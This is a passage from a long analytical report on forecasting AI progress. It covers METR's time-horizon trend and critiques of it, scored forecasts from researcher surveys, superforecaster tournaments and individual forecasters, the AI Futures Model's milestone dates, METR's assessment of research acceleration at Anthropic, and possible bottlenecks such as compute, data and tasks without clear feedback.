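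Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. When they plotted the models' estimated abilities directly, on a suitably chosen scale, the result was almost identical to METR's chart. So the chart seems to track a real and fairly steady rise in ability, even if some of the times on its axis are wrong.

The result matters more for tasks longer than METR's data cover. The tasks Nguyen and Fithian analysed run up to about 30 hours, and they see no reason why each doubling of length beyond that should add the same amount of difficulty. The horizon trend could therefore speed up or slow down even if the models kept improving at the same rate. At a rate that now doubles the horizon every 3.6 months, going from 100 hours to 1,000 would take a year if each doubling of length still added the same difficulty, six months if it added half as much, and two years if it added twice as much.

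### Errors in the human times

METR treats the human time for each task as exact, although it often comes from a few attempts or an estimate. In November 2026 ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, recalculated the trend with this uncertainty included. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were less secure:

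- Their error ranges widened by 14%.
- They rose by 28–47% when the analysis took account of people who had tried a task and failed. METR averages only the successful attempts, which makes tasks look quicker than they are.
- They moved by a factor of 2.3 up or down if all the human times were off in the same direction by as much as individual people typically differ.

An error that multiplies every task's human time by the same factor does not change the doubling time. If all the human times are twice as long as they should be, every horizon is too, but the ratio between any two horizons stays the same.

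An error that grows with task length would not cancel out. For instance, METR may have recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look too short. Going from one minute to eight hours takes 8.9 doublings. If people as skilled as those who did the shorter tasks would need 16 hours for the eight-hour tasks, the same progress was 9.9 doublings, and a doubling time of 196 days should be 176. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and asked METR for the data. METR also relies on estimated times most for the longest tasks, so if experts overestimate how long week-long projects take, recent growth has been slower than it looks.

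### Work outside the task suite

METR's original tasks come with complete instructions and results that a program can check, but most jobs involve other people, unwritten background knowledge and goals that are hard to score. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

The growth rate of time horizons may carry over to other fields better than their length does. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method beyond software and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. In some fields the measure hardly works. As Nguyen and Fithian recount, METR found that how long a video-understanding task takes humans was a poor guide to whether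 AI models could do it, and Mertens and colleagues (2026) later found the same for a broad range of economically relevant work.

METR's November 2026 update included several tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's own researchers to score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR still saw progress in the evaluation designs, rating those of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. But two ratings a year apart are not enough to estimate a doubling time, and METR has only a few tasks of this kind.

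Tests on ordinary office work support the same conclusion. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) gives 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, based on figures the companies published about their internal tasks. Estimates for the same models based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. METR had not measured these models, so the estimates were extrapolated from a broader index of benchmark scores, which may explain part of the gap. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that nobody could complete. If 15% of the tasks employees assign are impossible, a model has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach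 80% overall.

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If horizons on messy work also double every 3.6 months, they are about 18 months behind the benchmark. If they double once a year, they will take about five years to reach the benchmark's present level, and the gap will keep widening. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Four months is too short to establish a growth rate, particularly if employees hand over harder work as the models improve.

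## How forecasts of AI progress have turned out

People were forecasting AI progress long before METR began measuring it, and many of their forecasts can now be checked. The famous early forecasts greatly overestimated progress, but most of those that researchers have scored since 2022 underestimated it, at least on tests of what AI systems can do.

### Forecasts that came too early

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, 29 years after their deadline. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do, but in 1985 they were still far from being able to. Simon and Newell did have some evidence, since they had helped write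 a program that proved theorems in elementary logic, and they expected similar methods to solve harder problems.

Many of the failed forecasts of the 2010s were about driverless cars, but forecasts about other uses of AI failed too. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who then worked at Google and the University of Toronto, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. Five years later hospitals were still short of radiologists. In December 2024 Elon Musk wrote that AI was increasingly likely to surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. At the end of 2025, the best model METR had tested still failed about half of the software tasks that take an expert five hours. In January 2025 Musk also expected Tesla to build several thousand humanoid robots that year and put them to useful work, which it did not do.

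Company leaders' forecasts are not always too early. At the beginning of 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said his company might be a year and a half away from solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven mathematical questions that each carry a $1 million prize. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* describes how hard it was to decide whether to take this seriously. Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that on 28 August 2026 OpenAI set about 10,000 AI agents to work on one of the problems, which concerns the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow. The agents solved it within 88 hours, about two months later than Hassabis had suggested and at a different company.

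### Surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace and co-authors have run three surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the two later surveys and compares them with the one from 2016. Each participant gave three year-and-probability pairs for an event. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves.

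| Survey | Participants | Even odds that machines can do every task | Even odds that machines can do every job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

In both questions, machines had to do the work better and more cheaply than people. Machines that can do every task can presumably do every job, yet the dates forecast in 2023 are 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues do not know why. The questions differed slightly. Before answering about jobs, people had to think about particular occupations, such as surgeon, and only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption.

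The forecasts also depended on how the question was asked. Half of the participants named the year by which an event would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of happening, and the other half gave the chance that it would happen within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For machines that can do every task, the first group's forecasts reached a 50% chance after 17 years, and the second group's after 34. Forecasts that double when the question is asked differently are unlikely to rest on a detailed picture of how AI will develop.

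The surveys also asked about narrower milestones. In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander graded the forecasts for 32 of them. The 2016 participants did well. Six of their median dates were too early and six too late, and only one milestone (beating the best humans at the video game Angry Birds) fell outside their 90% range.

The 2022 participants looked much worse, with nine milestones reached sooner than they expected and none later. That count is unfair to them, because the earliest date they gave was 2024, so by 2023 no milestone could have come later than they expected. But they had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon, which is better evidence that their forecasts were off. If those chances had been right, only about three of the 32 milestones would have come that early. Five of the nine arrived with ChatGPT, three months after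 the survey, when participants had expected them to take four to ten years. Others had happened before the survey. For example, an AI beat top poker players in 2019, but the participants expected this in 2027.

Alexander suspects that the success of the 2016 survey was partly luck. People may say in any year that a medium-hard problem is "five to ten years away" because that sounds about right. Over the six years between the surveys, the median milestone's expected date became three years later, half the shift that would occur if people always gave the same number of years. If participants do answer this way, their forecasts will look accurate when the event happens to come on time, but a survey repeated just before the event would still put it years away.

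Participants in the 2023 survey also misjudged the order of events, expecting AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could produce publishable mathematical theorems. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that they gave AI even odds of producing such theorems within 22 years and of solving a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty within 27. AI did the mathematics in less than three years.

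### The 2022 tournament

AI researchers are not trained forecasters, so superforecasters, who have a record of accuracy, might predict AI progress better. Most superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They forecast 172 questions about threats to humanity, 38 of which had known answers by mid-2025.

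The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that the tournament's forecasters had assigned to AI outcomes that later occurred.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
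| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

If we treat these answers as forecasts on four yes-or-no questions, the superforecasters get a Brier score of 0.82 and the experts get 0.58, both worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% to every question. But better language models contributed to all four results, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four independent ones.

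Forecasters had some warning that they might underestimate progress. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) describes an earlier set of forecasts for MATH and MMLU, which its author had scored about a year before. The actual results were far into the upper tail of those forecasts.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. Yet individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not beat the extended trend.

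### A survey of forecasts for 2025

The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked its readers around the end of 2024 to forecast the state of AI a year later, and 421 people answered. They were an unusual group, since most had some experience in AI and half expected machines to be better and cheaper than people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

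| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is the human baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
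| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

These forecasters did well on the benchmarks, though some forecasts were too high and others too low. On SWE-bench Verified, some forecasters argued that scores climb quickly once they reach the steep part of an S-curve, so they predicted a score close to the maximum. They were also surprised when OpenAI raised its own rating of its models' chemical and biological risks from medium to high. The median forecaster had given this a 30% chance.

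The largest error was on revenue, which came in at almost twice the forecast. About half of the miss came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the true figure at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion, or 1.36 times as high. The other half came from underestimating growth. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow by a factor of 3.4, but it grew by a factor of about 4.8, or 1.4 times as much.

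### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Most surveys ask a different group each time, so it is hard to tell who has a good record. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel puts new questions every month to the same computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people in the AI industry, along with superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) covers the first three rounds, with 339 experts. On many questions, panellists give a range as well as a middle value. About half of the spread in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

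Few of the questions have been settled so far. In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. This is weak evidence of five years of progress in a few weeks, because the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. A reader pointed out below the post that earlier models had between them already solved three. Five out of 15 is also compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 62%.

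In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the longest time horizon that any model would reach at 80% reliability by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a time horizon of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

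Growth from 1.5 hours on 20 April to 3.4 hours at the end of the year means one doubling every 216 days. The median expert seems to have extended METR's trend since 2019, or a slightly slower one. Extending the faster trend since 2023 would have given a forecast of 5.8 hours.

The same experts gave even odds that a model would reach eight hours at 80% reliability by 2030, and the superforecasters gave even odds by 2028. A model may already have done so. METR put Mythos Preview's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, and its 80% horizon was about a fifth of that lower limit. METR's new tasks suggest that the best recent models have a 50% horizon of a working week. If the same ratio applies to them, their 80% horizon is around eight hours, but this is a rough guess because METR has changed its tasks.

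The panel also gave a median probability of about 20% that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030, and the median expert gave 60% by 2040. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works on the panel, gave 40% for 2030 but only 2% for 2027. He had read the rules of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes and waits at least two years after a solution is published before accepting it. If the panel applies those rules, OpenAI's 2026 proof cannot count before 2028, and Mayland's 2% forecast for 2027 will score almost perfectly even though AI had solved the problem by that year.

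### Cotra's 24-hour forecast

Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, made new forecasts in January 2026, when the longest 50% time horizon was about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra raised this to 24 because growth might have sped up. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was 40.

Cotra withdrew the forecast on 5 March, persuaded by the results of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, on individual long tasks. Of the 19 software tasks in the suite that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours, the model had solved 14 at least once. AI agents had also written a web browser and a compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months. With ten months to go, she no longer found it plausible that agents would fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December. She now guessed that they would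 succeed half the time on tasks that take a person more than 100 hours.

Cotra also had a reason to expect faster growth at longer task lengths. A project of many months usually breaks down into pieces of a few weeks, whereas a one-hour debugging job can't be usefully divided among several people. An AI that can reliably do each piece might manage much longer projects if other AIs can divide up the work and keep good records. She thought this probably wouldn't work completely, because dividing a project well is itself a long task.

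METR's November figure of about 40 hours is far above the median of her January forecast but at its 80th percentile, and it is less than half her March guess. The January forecast was too low, but its range was not unreasonable, and the March revision may have gone too far.

In August, Cotra reviewed ten other forecasts in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). She had given AI an 80% chance of doing each of five easier tasks by the end of the year, and a 20% chance of doing each of five harder ones. If these probabilities were perfectly calibrated, AI would be expected to do about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by then. By mid-August it had done about three of the easier tasks and, arguably, one of the harder ones, which was to produce a publishable mathematical result. AI systems had also achieved a perfect score at that summer's mathematical olympiad.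 But no AI was close to organising a wedding for 100 guests, and it was unclear whether one could organise a child's birthday party.

### Miscalculation, caution and the choice of questions

Exponential growth bias could produce forecasts like these, but there is little sign of it where the reasoning is visible. Cotra compounded correctly but started from a doubling time that turned out to be too long. The panel also seems to have carried an old growth rate forward in its forecast for the 80% horizon. The bias more plausibly explains the tournament forecasts. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* puts the superforecasters' expected growth in spending on AI training at 6% to 11% a year, compared with 34% to 91% in Epoch AI's estimates. Over ten years, 11% growth multiplies spending by 2.8 and 34% growth multiplies it by 19. Forecasters who estimated future amounts without working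 out the yearly growth they implied could easily have ended up this low, but so could anyone who expected the boom to end.

Caution explains more of the underestimates of AI progress. Predicting no change worked well in the tournament because many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, and someone who has learned from such questions will expect little to happen in AI too. It is harder to judge whether this caution was reasonable, because the olympiad result alone can't show that the superforecasters were wrong to give it only a 2.3% chance. The same people were not cautious about every technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were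 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

The choice of questions also exaggerates how much forecasters underestimate AI progress. A test is only interesting to forecast while models still do badly on it, and a record score cannot fall. If the record is 7%, a forecast of 14% can be too high by at most 7 percentage points, but too low by as much as 86. Cotra notes that she chose her milestones partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks tend to be easier for AI. Training methods that rely on automatic marking are also better suited to such tasks.

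The timing of the scoring adds to this. A question about the best result by the end of 2026 can be settled in May if progress is fast, but otherwise can't be scored until the year is over. The panel's two early surprises, in programming and in time horizons, are of this kind, as were the nine milestones that participants in the 2022 survey had put too late. The AI Digest survey avoids the problem because all of its forecasts were for the same date, and its median forecaster was roughly right about benchmarks. But those forecasters expected much faster progress than most people did, so their accuracy doesn't make the tournament's low forecasts any less wrong. Most of the error probably came from outdated growth rates and a habit of expecting little change, and less of it from bad arithmetic.

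### Short-term accuracy and long-term views

The tournament's organisers had hoped that accuracy on short-term questions would show whose long-term forecasts to trust, but the correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of various risks to humanity by 2100 was close to zero. Picking out the most accurate short-term forecasters therefore does little to settle the disagreement about the long term. They may still be good at long-term forecasting, but nobody knows yet which long-term estimates are right.

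The AI Digest survey gave a similar result. Participants who expected machines to surpass people at everything by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than the rest, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Two people can agree on next year's scores and still disagree by decades about when human-level AI will arrive, because they disagree about whether the benchmarks measure most of what matters or leave out the hard part.

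More of the tournament's questions come due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If he has, their Brier scores on the question will be 0.98 and 0.83, both very poor. If he hasn't, both scores will be below 0.01. Either result will be very weak evidence of which group to believe about 2050.

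## Models of AI progress and the obstacles they assume

Several forecasts of AI progress fell short because forecasters carried forward a growth rate that had already changed. A curve fitted to past results doesn't include the causes of growth, so it can't show when the rate is about to change again. A causal model calculates AI progress from its inputs, mainly computing power, algorithms, data and researchers' labour. A forecaster who expects one input to run short can use the model to work out how much the shortage would affect progress.

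Suppose computing power and better algorithms each supply half of AI's growth rate. If chip factories fall behind and computing power grows half as fast, progress slows by a quarter. A curve fitted to past growth would look the same whether computing power had supplied half of that growth or nearly all of it. A causal model separates the two contributions, but it needs many more numbers, and modelers have to guess any that haven't been measured.

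### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes a causal model by a small group of forecasters and gives dates for a series of milestones, including these four.

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | A leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | The company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI |
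| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI matches or beats the best human experts in almost every kind of mental work |
| Artificial superintelligence | AI is ahead of the best humans by twice as much as they are ahead of the median professional |

An AI that writes all of a company's code still can't replace its researchers, because they also decide which experiments are worth running and what the results mean. The forecasters call this skill research taste, and an AI that has reached the first milestone still needs it to reach the second.

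The model measures progress in effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × software efficiency

Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train an AI system. Software efficiency measures how much less calculation today's methods need than older ones to reach the same performance. Effective compute is the product of the two, so if developers use ten times as much calculation and their methods become three times as efficient, effective compute grows thirtyfold.

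Nobody knows how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires. The forecasters estimate it with an anchor, a measurable quantity they extrapolate to the milestone. Their first anchor was METR's time horizon, but they had to guess how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need. They also assumed that each doubling of the horizon would be easier than the last, because an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length has, in effect, an infinite horizon. When Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, replaced this assumption with plain exponential growth, his date for an Automated Coder moved five years later, to 2034. So even a causal model's forecast can depend largely on the shape of a fitted curve.

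By August 2026 the group had added two more anchors, company revenue and coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, preferred coding uplift and gave a simple version of the calculation. It assumes that uplift minus 1, the extra speed that AI provides, grows exponentially:

time to Automated Coder = doubling time · log2((uplift needed - 1) / (uplift now - 1))

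Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Going from 2 to 20 takes log2(19), or about 4.2, doublings, so the Automated Coder would arrive after 21 months, in May 2028. But estimates of current uplift varied widely. A METR study had found 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because enthusiastic users of AI were less likely to take part. Staff at Anthropic had reported about 4. With the other numbers unchanged, a current uplift of 1.2 would move the arrival date to May 2029, and a current uplift of 4 would move it to September 2027.

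The last part of the model is a feedback loop in which better AI does more of the research, which improves software efficiency and produces better AI. But good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. If the feedback loop is the stronger effect, each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 0.7 times as long as the last, five doublings take under three years, compared with nearly seven and a half if each takes 1.2 times as long. In the December 2025 version, the middle estimate of this ratio was 1.2 for the effect of research taste alone, but the doublings got faster in 38% of simulations.

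### Revisions in both directions

The group's earlier forecasts accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. They considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians were later because they thought a long delay was possible. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing the scenario.

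Unless the table states otherwise, its dates are medians for an Automated Coder.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 (intelligence explosion) | 2030 (a slightly stronger coder) |
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Probably 2027 (Superhuman AI Researcher) | Probably 2027 (Superhuman AI Researcher) |

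In December 2025 the group moved its forecasts later, mostly because it had found faults in its old model. With typical inputs, the new version put superhuman coding five years later than the old one. About two of those years came from assuming that AI speeds up research less before coding is fully automated. The group had not noticed that in its old model, an AI that doubled the speed of research would double the rate of progress forever, even as ideas became harder to find. Another year came from including the computing power that experiments need, and another from expecting slower growth in computing power and staff. Disappointing time-horizon data accounted for only about seven months.

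Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their dates earlier in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April, because AI had improved faster than they expected. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The second change removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate. It came from a judgement about what a time horizon means in practice, which more time-horizon data could not have settled.

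The group also compared events with its own scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario described, and they later raised this estimate to about 75%. At 65%, the scenario's 2027 events would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. By August, Kokotajlo was getting similar dates for an Automated Coder from the three anchors and this comparison. But he had chosen the inputs for all three anchors himself, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

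### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The November revision followed an investigation from August to October 2026, in which Anthropic let METR staff examine internal data and interview about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the underlying estimates, which come from an index that combines many benchmarks.

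| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The lower figure for all developers could mean that the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the later speed-up. It could also mean that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. The apparent trend also depends on whether unreleased models are counted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at released models could see one jump, with Claude Mythos Preview, and an otherwise steady rate of progress.

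METR guessed that AI's own help accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, though other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. But Anthropic, which had the right to redact the report, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR noted that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can check some of the benchmark analysis but have to trust METR's judgement about the cause.

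Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models. METR disagreed with Anthropic on one point in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), finding it plausible that the company's models had already crossed an early warning threshold for automated research in July.

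Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from METR's figures that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. All the forecasters now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development, and gave Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Their simpler extrapolations put the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. The full model's median was February 2027 when they kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7 figure.

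How much the group should have changed its view depends on how much it trusted the old model and the new measurement. If the old estimate of 4% was right, the odds against a speed-up of 1.7 were 24 to 1. To make the odds even, METR's report would have to be 24 times as likely if the speed-up was real as if it was not. The report may not be strong enough evidence for that, because its ranges are so wide and so much of what it rests on is hidden. But the group also had good reason to doubt the 4%, since it had already found several serious faults in its models.

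Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much faster researchers would have to work to double progress. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate and better software used to supply half of all progress, software must now improve three times as fast. If it used to supply two-thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cotra assumed that labour and experiment compute matter equally:

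research progress = √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays on trend, tripling research progress takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty and for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra guessed that AI must be multiplying researchers' labour by about ten. Informal polls among Anthropic staff gave about twelve.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) found figures like these implausible. He calculated that a company whose researchers worked seven times as fast because of AI would rather fire 98% of them than give up the AI. A survey at OpenAI asked researchers what they would sacrifice to keep using the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Their median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff, which Tadepalli converted into a labour speed-up of about 1.3 times. That would make overall progress only 10–12% faster.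 The survey probably understates AI's total contribution, because GPT-5.2 was already useful, but its results are hard to reconcile with a tenfold gain.

Tadepalli also suggested that the speed-up could have come from faster growth in experiment compute. METR had ruled this out only for training compute. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power. If experiment compute had grown to twice its trend level, that alone could have made progress 1.24 times as fast.

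### Chips, electricity and data

The AI Futures Project lists chip production, electricity, investment and hiring among the inputs whose growth could slow. The December 2025 version of its model already assumed slower growth in computing power, though by August 2026 Halstead expected companies to invest more than the model assumed. METR found that progress sped up without faster growth in training compute, which suggests that chips were not limiting Anthropic's progress in 2026. But the company's training compute was still growing, so the finding doesn't show how much progress would slow if that growth stopped.

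A chip shortage would be harder to work around than most obstacles because companies use the same chips to train new models, test ideas and run the AI systems that do research. Using more chips for one of these would leave fewer for the others.

A shortage of training data is harder to assess. The AI Futures Model assumes that data improve in step with algorithms. Lifland guessed that modelling data properly would move his dates slightly later, especially if developers can't rely on AI-generated data. Kokotajlo thought that AI systems' need for far more examples than people was a plausible limitation, but he was not sure that developers had to solve this before AI could automate AI research.

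Erdil saw the problem as one of algorithms. For most tasks, developers already have as much data as a person learns from, so an algorithm as good as the brain's would be enough. Erdil assumed that finding such an algorithm would take between 10^30 operations, roughly the most that developers could already have used, and 10^45, an upper limit on what evolution could have used, with each power of ten in between equally likely. If the total computation developers had used grew a thousandfold by 2030, it would cover three of the fifteen powers of ten, which gives a 20% chance of success. Erdil halved this to allow for errors in the reasoning, but thought the true probability of human-level AI by 2030 was well above 10%, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation.

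### Experiments limited by computing power

If AI makes researchers much faster, they may spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that METR's findings count against the strongest version of this idea, which holds that faster researchers achieve little unless computing power also grows faster. The pace of progress had roughly doubled, and in his view only labour had grown faster than before. That argument is weaker if Tadepalli is right that experiment compute also grew faster than usual.

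Davidson still thinks computing power could plausibly become the bottleneck later. Suppose a research project used to take four days of people's work and one day of waiting for results. If AI makes the people ten times as fast, the project takes 1.4 days instead of five, but speeding them up further can never bring it below one day, because the wait stays the same.

| Speed of researchers | Progress under Cotra's formula | Progress with one day of waiting |
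|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 10 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 5.0 |

The two assumptions give nearly the same result at a tenfold speed-up, which is roughly what Cotra inferred for Anthropic. The limit would become visible only at much larger speed-ups, just as the ceiling of an S-curve is not visible in early data.

Some algorithms may also work only at large scale, so researchers can't discover them with small experiments. Davidson thinks this is also still possible, although METR saw no obstacle that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR's view carries some weight because its staff saw the internal data. But according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge how carefully METR looked for them.

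Davidson concluded that AI would automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but he made a smaller change to his estimate of whether progress would then keep accelerating. Even if it didn't, he expected automation to double or triple the speed of progress.

### Tasks without clear feedback

Developers can train AI systems intensively on tasks that a program can grade, such as writing code that passes a test. It is harder to train them to manage a team or choose a research direction, because the results may take months to appear and people disagree about what counts as success. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) points out that much of the evidence for Anthropic's acceleration comes from tasks with clear answers.

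Research taste may be less of an obstacle than it once seemed. Halstead cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research, a new evaluation group, in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts. But those tests used tasks with verifiable answers, and METR's attempts to test judgement have given much less impressive results.

Tadepalli argues that this obstacle matters most after AI has automated AI research. The AI Futures Model treats the step from a Superhuman AI Researcher to an AI that surpasses experts in every field as more of the same kind of progress. People who expect slower progress often dispute that step, because AI may need data from hospitals, courts or factories that AI companies can't produce internally. METR studied only AI research, so its findings give them little reason to change their minds.

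### Slow adoption

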